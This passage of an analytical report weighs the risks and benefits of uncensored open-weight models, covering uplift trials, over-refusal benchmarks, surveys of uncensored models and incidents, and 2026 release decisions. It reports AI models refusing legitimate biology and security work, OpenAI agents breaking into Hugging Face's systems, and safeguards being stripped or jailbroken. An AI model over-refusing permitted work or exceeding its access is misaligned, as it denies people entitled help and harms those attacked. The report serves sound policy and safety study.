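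The web-search baseline is a clear improvement on measuring compliance alone, and more tests should have one, but it still only compares one text with another. An automated search may also miss what a patient person would find in a library or a specialist forum, which would make the models look more useful than they are. The compliance rates of the two models without safeguards do not measure the quality of their answers.

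### A trial with people

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare how often each group succeeds. Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigning 153 novices to work with or without language models in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus.

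Access to the models did not significantly change how many people completed the core set of tasks. In the group with models, 5.2% completed them, compared with 6.6% of the group with only the internet. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but even that difference fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

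This result leaves open whether models help, because only about nine people in the whole trial finished the core tasks, too few to reveal anything but an enormous effect. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12%. The range for the pooled estimate is compatible with a model that hinders people slightly and with one that more than doubles their chances. The result also applies to models without safeguards only to the extent that the models in the trial answered freely, because any help that safeguards withheld would have reduced the measured benefit.

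Models in 2025 already did very well on biology exams but did little to help novices in the lab. Part of the reason is that an exam has no control group. A model that scores 85% adds nothing for a person who could have looked up the same answers, and the comparison group in the trial could look things up. An exam also supplies the right question, while a novice whose cells are dying may not know which of a dozen details to mention, and can't tell a good answer from a bad one that sounds confident. Some of the skill is also manual, and written advice helps only so much with that.

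Errors also compound over long procedures. Suppose a project has ten steps, each step depends on a correct answer, and any mistake ruins the project. Someone relying on a model that is right 68% of the time would finish about 2% of the time. With a model that is right 85% of the time, they would finish about 20% of the time, so a 25% increase in accuracy makes success about nine times as likely. Benchmark scores can therefore rise for years while almost nobody completes the real task, and then a modest further improvement can matter a great deal. In real projects, people notice mistakes and try again, so a single error is less likely to ruin the work, but a null result from mid-2025 is still poor evidence about models released 18 months later.

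Hacking tests are much closer to real misuse than biology tests are. The model writes the code, runs it and checks whether it worked, so it doesn't depend on a novice's manual skill or judgement. When Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack, no human had to carry out its advice. However, the network had no active defenders, an intentional route to the target, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI's figures for months of lag and Anthropic's exploit counts are better evidence of real danger than a biology exam score, but they are stronger evidence for poorly defended targets than for well-defended ones.

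None of these studies measured *r* itself. A trial could do so for a single task by adding a third group, so that one group had only the internet, another had the safety-trained model and the third had a stripped copy. The difference in results between the last two groups would be the uplift from removing the safeguards. If novices rarely complete the task, each group would need several hundred people. The organisers would also have to find a harmless task that the safety-trained model still refuses to help with.

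## Studies of what refusals cost legitimate users

The benefit in the asymmetry claim, *b*, consists mostly of answers that a safety-trained model withholds from people with good reasons to ask. Researchers call it over-refusal when a model declines a harmless or legitimate request. A model over-refuses if it won't explain how to kill a frozen program because the question contains the word "kill". It also over-refuses if it won't help a hospital's security staff analyse malware on their own network, though that decision is harder because a criminal might send the same request.

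### Benchmarks of harmless requests

An over-refusal benchmark is a set of requests that look dangerous but that its makers judge to be safe. A model's score is the share it refuses. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known early benchmarks, XSTest, which had 250 hand-written prompts, and OR-Bench, which had 80,000 prompts. OR-Bench's makers found that models with stronger safety training tended to over-refuse more.

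Recent models have almost solved XSTest but not its successors. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports August 2026 tests of six models on XSTest, the hard part of OR-Bench and a newer benchmark, FalseReject.

| Harmless requests refused | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, by the model | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
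| Claude Opus 5, by a filter | 1.2% | 17.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

The harder benchmarks deliberately use harmless requests that models tend to refuse, so Haiku 4.5 refuses fewer than 45% of ordinary harmless requests.

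On OR-Bench-Hard, a filter outside the model blocked about three quarters of the requests that Opus 5 left unanswered. Making an uncensored model by removing refusals from its weights does not remove a filter on the developer's servers, and someone running an ordinary open-weight model can already do without one.

Some researchers use "over-refusal" for a different fault, which is excessive caution during a task the agent has already accepted. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether AI agents at work proceed and hold back at the right times. Models wrongly held back at 28.1% of opportunities and wrongly went ahead at 1.0%. An uncensored model may do no better.

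### Biologists

Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differed only in the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, or a toxin or protein from a tightly regulated organism. A model that refuses the human-protein version can't be reacting to a dangerous target. Across 19 models, refusal rates for that version ranged from 0% to 91.5%.

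| Model | Human protein refused | Toxin or regulated organism refused | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 66.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3 |

The move from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 was a bad bargain on this test. The older model already refused every request in the riskiest version, so the newer one could only add refusals of safer work, and it more than doubled them for human proteins. Grok 4.20 shows that a developer can do much better. It refused almost no harmless work, yet it refused every one of 15 plainly harmful requests in a separate check, as the Claude models did. (The riskiest version in the table still describes legitimate research, so a refusal there is not always right.)

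A second benchmark found a milder problem. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Most answered more than 98% of 144 benign biology questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, 76.3%, and its refusals were concentrated on questions close to dangerous subjects.

Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of harmless tasks in one of the two benchmarks and answered about 98% or more in the other. This may be partly because Weidener and colleagues asked for detailed design work, while many of the benign questions in BioTIER were short and conceptual. Refusal rates also moved by 27 to 87 percentage points when Weidener and colleagues reworded the instructions that come before a question, in the three models they tested from companies other than Anthropic. Laboratories should therefore try a model on their own work before choosing it.

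Refusals on a hosted service can also change without notice. Marshall and colleagues retested four models within weeks, and the refusal rates of three had shifted by 12 to 28 points on high-risk requests. Encouragingly, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of those requests to 73.5%, while its answer rate on benign questions changed by no more than about two points. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar result from November, when Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests, second among 13 models, and answered 97.2% of the benign ones.

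The results are worse for agents, which use data files and tools to work through long tasks. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that hid a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

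Filters caused most of these refusals. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. One routine task was to design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as antivenom researchers do. One hazardous task never mentioned a toxin, and only an attached file revealed the danger. A filter that reacts to words is likely to block the first task and allow the second.

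Wintermute and colleagues wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, which puts filters at a disadvantage in the comparison. They also accept that a cautious developer might deliberately have its model refuse some of the routine tasks. Still, a refusal at any step can end an agent's whole task. If each of ten steps had an independent 5% chance of a refusal that ended the task, about 40% of tasks would fail.

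### Security defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refused 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Models refused 34.3% of requests for malware analysis and 43.8% of those for system hardening, which means closing off a computer's weaknesses before someone exploits them.

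These models date from 2024, so the rates may be outdated. Campbell and colleagues also searched for typical phrases to detect refusals, and counted vague answers and advice to consult a professional as refusals. Jordan found that phrase-matching can overcount or undercount refusals. It gave a refusal rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini, compared with 20.9% from AI judges, and 7.0% for Opus 5, compared with 11.5% from the judges.

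In a more recent case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. The company turned to GLM-5.2 to investigate because the guardrails on leading US models had blocked its requests for help, according to Axios. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows that refusals can get in the way during a real emergency. It is also weak support for uncensored models, since the model Axios names is GLM-5.2 itself, not a version with its safeguards removed.

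Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue that banning whole topics causes much of the burden on defenders. They want developers to judge a request by what it would contribute to an attack, how risky and technically complex it is, how much it would help defence, and how often legitimate users need it, rather than by the user's stated intentions.

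### Claims about who is asking

There is good reason to ignore stated intentions. In the competition, models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, such as being on the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. Students may have mentioned authorisation mainly in sensitive requests, so Campbell and colleagues reworded refused requests to leave it out. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because refused requests sometimes succeed on a second attempt.

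In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, claiming to be a researcher had the opposite effect, raising compliance from 17% to 42%. The two studies tested different models and requests, but together they suggest that a model may answer a terrorist who lies about being a researcher and refuse an honest defender because she explained her job. A developer can avoid this by checking identity outside the conversation, or by basing refusals only on what the answer would contain.

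Content moderators and people who study extremism probably run into the same problem, since they work daily with material that models learn to avoid. The evidence is thin because the security and biology studies did not cover them. In the terrorism pilot, more than half of the requests failed even when the user claimed to be a researcher. This is only indirect evidence, because those requests sought help with terrorism, and someone classifying propaganda needs a different kind of answer.

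### Which benefits need an uncensored model?

According to the headline of the NPR story on uncensored models, they are "free, private, and will never say 'no'". The first two advantages come from open weights, and only the third comes from removing refusals. People also often credit uncensored models with specialised skill, which comes from training.

An ordinary open-weight model already offers privacy, control and low cost. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $6.12 per task with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6. Most research that needs the weights can also use the ordinary version. Researchers who study refusal itself may need a copy with its safeguards removed, but they can usually make their own.

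The most direct benefit of an uncensored model is fewer refusals. However, the worst over-refusal in these studies was mostly in closed models, whose weights the public can't modify. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, is an exception if Weidener and colleagues' result is right. A biologist whose request Opus 4.7 refuses could try DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model that refused none of the human-protein tasks, instead of an uncensored model.

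In the invented example, an uncensored copy of an open-weight model had to give legitimate users more than 10.8 of extra benefit to justify its harm. Suppose the original provides a benefit of 100 by answering 97% of legitimate requests. If the other 3% are worth as much on average, a copy that answers them adds about 3. At the 6.6% refusal rate of Llama 3.3 in the security competition, it would add about 7. At the 3% rate, the copy would reach 10.8 only if the refused requests were worth three and a half times as much, on average, as the answered ones. That is possible, since a defender may value one answer very highly during a break-in.

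Better-calibrated refusals would provide much of this benefit to everyone, and the results for Grok and Gemini suggest that developers have room to improve. Vetted access could cover professionals who need riskier answers. Marshall and colleagues propose refusing the most dangerous questions for nearly everyone, answering a middle tier for verified researchers, and answering the rest freely. This scheme would suit a university virologist better than a student or an independent researcher with no institution to vouch for them.

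The strongest case for a public uncensored model therefore rests on people who need answers that ordinary models refuse, can't send their data to a hosted service, can't get vetted access to suitable weights, and lack the skill to remove refusals themselves. A freelance malware analyst with confidential client files might be one such person. None of these studies counted such people or measured the total benefit of uncensored models, so *b* remains as uncertain as *r*.

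### What Z.ai's vulnerability count proves

Specialised skill can greatly benefit defenders. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* reports that independent tests found GLM-5.2 competitive on specific tasks in detecting flaws and investigating incidents. Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities across 269 software projects. Some were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

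Many people will be safer if most of these flaws are real and software maintainers fix them, but the count doesn't establish either. When the technology company noze examined Z.ai's public ledger on 18 August for its analysis *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai had disclosed only 53 of the findings and was keeping the other 2,383 under embargo. Embargoes are normal while maintainers prepare fixes, but this one meant outsiders could check very little. The severity is also unclear, because Axios describes more than 1,000 of the flaws as critical or high, while SC Media calls the same group medium to high.

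GLM-5.3's contribution is also hard to determine. SC Media attributes the discoveries to that model, but Axios attributes them to Z.ai's GLM models in general. One security firm, Clouditera, had submitted 56% of the entries, and university laboratories had submitted many others. The total doesn't show how much the experts at these organizations contributed, or how many of the flaws they would have found with older tools.

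Anthropic publishes a fuller breakdown for its closed models. By 2 November 2026, Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of those. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, some without outside review, and maintainers had patched 629. That is fewer than 2% of the candidates, though the number will probably rise because patches take time. Anthropic says human review is the bottleneck. Some methods also produce far more false leads. In a search by the CyberGym team, which built a benchmark for reproducing known flaws, 759 crashes led to nine confirmed new vulnerabilities, according to noze.

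Z.ai announced its total two weeks before it planned to release GLM-5.3's weights, so defenders had found these flaws without public weights, let alone an uncensored version. Public weights could still help a company scan private code that it can't send to Z.ai. But the ledger covers open-source projects, so it doesn't show how large that benefit would be.

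## Surveys of uncensored models in circulation and records of harm

Researchers have searched the public sites where people share uncensored models and collected cases of crimes and attacks that involved AI, because experiments can't show how many people use these models or what they do with them. The searches have found thousands of models but provide very little information about harm. The collected cases describe real harm, though most of it came from models that still had their safeguards.

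### Counting the models

The latest large count is *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, published in September 2026 by the AI security company 10a Labs. The company searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and went through everything posted by 15 prolific uploaders. It found 17,727 repositories (pages that hold the files for a model or dataset) dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. GPT-5 then classified 30% of them as false hits, 3,471 as original uncensored models, 8,164 as repackaged copies compressed to run on ordinary computers, 547 as blends of several models, and 178 as harmful datasets.

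Production sped up after a new tool automated the removal of refusals in late 2025. People uploaded about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before the tool and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The tool probably explains most of the increase, at least at first. In November 2025, people used it to make 132 originals, or 55.5% of the month's total. They made about 106 in other ways, which is not far above the old average.

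The danger has probably grown less than the fourfold rise in uploads suggests, though. One uploader covered 72 families of models in 79 days, and many of these variants must do much the same things, so a tenth uncensored version of a small chatbot adds little to what the first made possible.

Two surveys of uncensored models reached different totals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted 8,608 repositories. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted 11,598 models, even though its data collection ended two months earlier.

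| | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collected up to | September 2025 | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| Total | 8,608 | 11,598 | 12,360 |
| Share that are compressed copies | about half | 75% | 66% |
| Method | Keywords | Ancestry and training data | Keywords, then an AI classifier |
| Likely source of overcounting | Role-play models | Models that never had safety training | Unchecked AI judgements |

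Sokhansanj searched for words such as "uncensored", but also for "roleplay", which brings in models made for writing fiction that may refuse as often as any other. Lin and colleagues used a program that inferred a model was probably uncensored if it descended from a known uncensored model or was trained on data with the refusals removed. This method also finds models whose names don't indicate that they are uncensored.

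Lin and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards, including those that never had any. The most downloaded model on their list is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an official release from the French company Mistral. Nobody removed its refusals, so it isn't an uncensored model in the sense used here.

Most of the entries in the two larger surveys are compressed copies. Excluding those and the datasets leaves 2,951 entries in the survey by Lin and colleagues and 4,018 in the one by 10a Labs. A few thousand is therefore a better estimate of the number of distinct models than twelve thousand, and many of those are variants of the same few models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and Mistral.

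No human checked how GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 repositories for 10a Labs, but Lin and colleagues tested similar methods on 2,436 models that they had already labelled. Their own method was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 85% for an older AI model that read each description and 74% for keyword matching alone. GPT-5 is probably more accurate than the older model, but even a 5% error rate would put nearly 900 repositories in the wrong category.

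The surveys agree more closely on how the models behave. Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models, which complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average, compared with 18.8% for five unmodified ones. Lin and colleagues used a different set of requests to test 84 uncensored models and 22 ordinary ones, and found compliance rates of 69.3% and 23.1%. The "uncensored" label is therefore mostly accurate, though a typical model with that label still refuses a quarter or more of harmful requests.

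Neither team checked whether the instructions in the answers would work. Some of the requests were unsafe only in a legal sense, such as Sokhansanj's questions that break Chinese rules on "social stability", which the unmodified models often answered. For plainly harmful requests, such as designing a phishing scam, compliance rose from near zero to over 75% after modification.

### Uploads, downloads and users

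The 8,608 repositories in Sokhansanj's survey were about 0.4% of the more than two million models on Hugging Face. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, compared with 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Uploads from five accounts received 60.6% of the 43.1 million, so most of the other uploads had few downloads.

The models that Lin and colleagues counted averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in all. About 73 million of these downloads, or 40%, were of seven official releases from Mistral and the research group EleutherAI, so the total is a poor measure of demand for uncensored models.

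Even an accurate download count would be a poor guide to the number of users. Hugging Face doesn't publish per-person figures, and one person may download the same model each time they start a new rented machine. The count can also be far lower than the number of users. Lin and colleagues describe an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users that ran on two uncensored models. In principle, one download of each could have served them all. Hugging Face's figures also exclude downloads from other sites.

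Finished applications are closer to actual use. 10a Labs searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 projects that ran on an uncensored model, recommended one or used one by default. It judged 411 (25%) explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the lack of safeguards. It called the other 1,232 (75%) ambiguous.

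There was no category for harmless projects, so a program that summarises contracts with an uncensored model would presumably count as ambiguous. About 16% of the 1,643 projects were tools for processing documents. The 25% figure is also uncertain because 10a Labs picked the 1,643 from 44,705 candidates. If its method wrongly accepted 1% of the unsuitable candidates, about 430 of the projects should have been excluded.

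Lin and colleagues did a similar search about a year earlier, in which two security professionals read the projects by hand. They found 229 applications and judged most of them benign and 14 (6%) malicious. All 14 were for role-play or storytelling with sexual or otherwise offensive content, including one that imitated Hitler. 10a Labs, by contrast, found 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators. Criminal use may have grown between the two searches, but their definitions differ too much to treat the rise from 6% to 25% as a trend.

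Few of these projects seem to be popular. The 1,643 had about 11,600 stars in total (a star is GitHub's version of a bookmark), an average of about seven each. The hacking tools that 10a Labs examined were ordinary programs built on general uncensored models, with instructions and an interface added to make them look and act malicious. A product made for harmful purposes therefore may not always be more capable than the general model it is built on.

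New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The climb began in mid-2025, months before the removal tool appeared. 10a Labs links the rise to a registry that lets people install a model with one command. If that is right, making uncensored models easy to run matters more than producing additional ones.

People often seem to want these models for sexual content. Lin and colleagues found that the makers of 3,446 models described them as suitable for "not safe for work" role-play, which is often erotic, while 413 (under 4%) mentioned offensive cybersecurity. Of 52 websites running on uncensored models, 37 offered this kind of role-play and ten offered hacking help or malicious code. The debate over releases is largely about biologists, network defenders and terrorists, but most users are probably none of these. The value adults get from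 writing erotica adds to *b*, but studies of refusals in biology and security leave it out, and people will disagree about how much it is worth.

### Copies that outlive the original

The people who remove safeguards and the people who spread the results are mostly different. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that made uncensored models and at least 1,011 that repackaged them, and only 24% of the makers also repackaged models. Most makers (61%) published a single model, whereas three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged copies. At least one of those three takes requests from users.

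Each original model has 2.4 copies on average. But one maker's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies, more than nine each, and without that maker the average falls to 1.9. Copies are therefore concentrated among popular models, and an obscure model with none could disappear for good when its page comes down.

The more copies of a model there are, the harder it is for a platform to remove them all. Suppose the platform has a 90% chance of finding each version, independently of the others. With an original and two copies, it would remove all three 73% of the time. With an original and nine copies, it would remove all ten only 35% of the time. Real copies often share a name, which makes them easier to find together, but no platform can delete files from people's own computers or from other platforms. Lin and colleagues found 33% of the models they studied on at least one of five other hosting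 sites.

After 10a Labs finished collecting its data, the account of one of the three big repackagers disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. This is the only real test so far, though an imperfect one, of how removing an account affects supply. 10a Labs reports that the models persist in copies held elsewhere but doesn't say how many survived. This is good evidence that removing an account doesn't eliminate the supply, but it tells us little about how much the supply falls.

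A developer should therefore treat a popular uncensored copy of its model as permanent. A plan to publish the weights, watch for misuse and take them down if it becomes serious works only until someone copies them, which may happen within hours for a well-known model. Someone who publishes an uncensored variant as an experiment and later regrets it also can't withdraw it once others have copied it.

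Taking copies down can still prevent some harm. In the invented example, a ready-made uncensored copy let unskilled misusers increase the harm from open weights by as much as 10.8. If a takedown cut that increase by a third because some people gave up looking, it would prevent 3.6. It would not reduce the other 49.2, which comes from the open weights themselves.

Permanence also matters less as a model ages. About 41% of the entries in the 10a Labs survey have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the open-weight models that worry government testers. Copies of these smaller models will still exist in 2030, but by then they will probably add almost nothing to what people can do with newer models. The concern is copies of models near the frontier, which are harder to run and less common.

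### Who was using what

Tech Against Terrorism, which ran the pilot test of 27 models, also tracks real incidents. Its tracker lists over 30 publicly known cases in which people involved in terrorism, extremist violence or other mass attacks used AI as an "operational assistant", according to the announcement carried by Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention congress. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths.

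The tracker shows that some attackers used AI, but not how much it helped them. Calling an attack "linked" to AI doesn't mean that the attackers would have failed without it. Experts interviewed in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* point out that a would-be terrorist can fairly easily find information about making bombs elsewhere on the internet.

The totals also don't separate guarded models from stripped ones. Other records suggest that guarded chatbots account for a good share of extremist use. *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes groups linked to ISIS and al-Qaeda getting help by circumventing safety filters, which they wouldn't have needed to do with a stripped model. An AI system wrote the entry's summary, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it fits NPR's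 reporting that people have planned mass violence with guarded chatbots.

The best-known computer intrusions also involved closed models, and no criminal had stripped the safeguards from them. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted used Anthropic's own models. The attackers in the Hugging Face break-in were hundreds of OpenAI's own agents. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) calls that break-in the most prominent of a series of such incidents.

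Stripped models may do more harm than the records show. Commercial chatbots appear in more records partly because far more people use them, including more criminals. But a company that hosts a chatbot can also read the conversations, close the account and publish a report, while nobody monitors a model on a private laptop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators learn of half the crimes involving hosted models but only 5% of those involving private ones. If they record 28 hosted cases and two private ones, the true figures would be about 56 and 40, a ratio of 1.4 to 1 instead of the recorded 14 to 1.

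This bias is probably weaker for terrorism than for hacking. After an attack, the police usually have a suspect and can search the suspect's computer, where a downloaded model takes up several gigabytes and is hard to miss. Hackers often work from another country and are never identified. If someone published the breakdown, a near-absence of stripped models from terrorism cases would therefore be much stronger evidence that attackers rarely use them than the same finding for hacking cases.

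Criminal forums provide some evidence that doesn't depend on arrests. Lin and colleagues searched three of them for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant listings. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build free substitutes for the criminal chatbots on sale. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes a market for "dark" language models that lack guardrails or have illicit uses built in.

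Thirty-two is a small number, but sellers have good reason not to name the free model behind a paid product. The role-play service with 14,000 users had renamed both of its models, and Lin and colleagues identified them only by reading its users' discussions. The listings show that criminals want these models and know how to get them, but not how many crimes followed. Sellers' descriptions of criminal chatbots are also not very reliable.

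The clearest harm in these surveys involves sexual content. Lin and colleagues cite reporting that the same service supplied role-play prompts associated with child sexual abuse. The service has since banned such prompts and begun to remove them, though some users look for ways around the ban. Unlike the terrorism records, this case links a harmful use to particular uncensored models.

### GLM-5.3 after a month

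Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, published *The cyber risk discourse is broken* on 6 October 2026, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights became public and a week after Fasano and colleagues published their warning about the model. Lambert saw "little public evidence that much has changed", as he quotes himself in a later post. The hosting company Donweb reported this point more strongly in its blog post *GLM-5.3*, writing that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model.

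These are different claims, and Lambert's own wording is the better evidence. Attribution is a very demanding standard because malicious code doesn't usually reveal which model wrote it, and an attacker running GLM-5.3 privately leaves no records with any provider. Suppose someone put the chance that the model had been behind a serious attack by 6 October at 50%. If such an attack had only a 10% chance of being publicly traced to the model within the month, the lack of an attribution should lower that estimate to about 47%. If the chance of tracing it were 80%, the estimate should fall to about 17%. The 10% chance seems closer to the truth.

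A large rise in attacks of all kinds would be visible even if nobody knew which model was responsible. Lambert's observation is therefore decent evidence against the immediate catastrophe that some people had predicted. He quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Claude Mythos. Lambert's observation is much weaker evidence against a slower increase in harm.

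One month is very little time for a criminal group to hear about the model, set it up, find a flaw, build an attack around it and get in. The victim then has to notice the attack, which spies in particular try to prevent. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, observes that AI good enough for scams and impersonation had been widely available for years without completely changing how attackers work. That could mean the danger is exaggerated, or that criminals are slow to adopt new tools. He also thinks attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, where dedicated teams can watch and block them. If he is right, records are least likely to include the attacks that matter most.

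Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, cites CrowdStrike's documentation of attackers using AI to help write malware and the systems that control it, and Google's documentation of AI-written scripts made for a single operation. This help is useful, but attackers already did this kind of work, so its effect is hard to detect in overall crime figures.

Within three weeks of Lambert's post, researchers disclosed so many critical software flaws that people began to speak of "Black October". The worst was in PHP, a language used by many websites, and let an attacker take over the server of an unpatched site. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his argument but admitted he was nervous about it, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for what was coming.

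The disclosures don't settle the matter either way. According to *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the people who found the PHP flaw used GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, and were trying to get the flaw fixed. A disclosed flaw is also not an attack. In Lambert's example, the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the page, though criminals lure people to web pages every day.

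Lambert went further in his original post and argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. The quiet month after GLM-5.3's release can't show that, because defenders had by then spent about five months using Mythos to look for flaws. Fasano and colleagues put the number of flaws found at more than 10,000. The month may have been quiet because the danger was always overstated, or because defenders had a head start that they would not have had in April.

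Either way, the episode is much better evidence about publishing weights than about removing safeguards. The released version of GLM-5.3 refused none of the simulated attacks in Irregular's tests, so a hacker had little reason to look for an uncensored copy.

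## Release decisions developers have made

In 2026, four companies had models that were good at turning software flaws into working attacks, and each had to decide who should get them. Anthropic first released its model to selected defenders and later sold a filtered version to the public. OpenAI trained a separate version for customers it had vetted. Moonshot and Z.ai published their models' weights. These decisions are easier to compare than most because the companies faced much the same problem within a few months of each other.

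### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release, as Chmura (2026) recounts in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. About 150 organisations received access instead, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). They used the model in Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in important software. Fasano and colleagues explain that Anthropic expected other developers' models to gain the same abilities eventually and wanted defenders to have a head start.

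Part of the worry was how quickly Mythos could write exploits. Anthropic later found that it needed only 31 minutes to write one for a publicly known flaw in Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Many organisations take days or weeks to install a security update, so an attacker with such a model could often exploit a flaw before they had fixed it.

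Anthropic had said from the start that wider access would depend on better safeguards. On 9 June it judged the safeguards good enough and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Glasswing's members got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity filters lifted. Both versions cost the same, so Anthropic wasn't using price to limit access to Mythos 5.

Fable 5's filters cover hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Anthropic worried that a rival could use distillation to train a model with some of Fable 5's abilities and release it without safeguards.

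The filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks in tests where nobody tried to evade them. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request. They found none in more than 1,000 hours. But UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief test, which suggests that a skilled team with more time might succeed. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every universal jailbreak. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people before they use one on a large scale.

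To help with this, Anthropic keeps all traffic on both versions for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. This is a problem for a company whose contracts forbid anyone else to store its data, even if the company never asks a dangerous question.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, describes the same split between a public version and a restricted one. By then organisations could apply for access to Mythos through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, whereas in April Anthropic had mostly chosen the users itself.

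### The Commerce Department's order

The June arrangement lasted three days. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export or transfer Fable or Mythos to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls export controls on AI models and on access to them unprecedented.

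The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers in response, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Presumably it could not quickly identify its users' nationalities.

According to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), the government feared that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. That may explain why the order treated the two versions alike, although Fable 5 had strong filters and Mythos 5 had vetted users. A foreign intelligence service is more likely than most attackers to defeat a filter or recruit someone inside a vetted company. But the order was very broad for that purpose, since it also cut off the American defenders whom Glasswing was meant to help.

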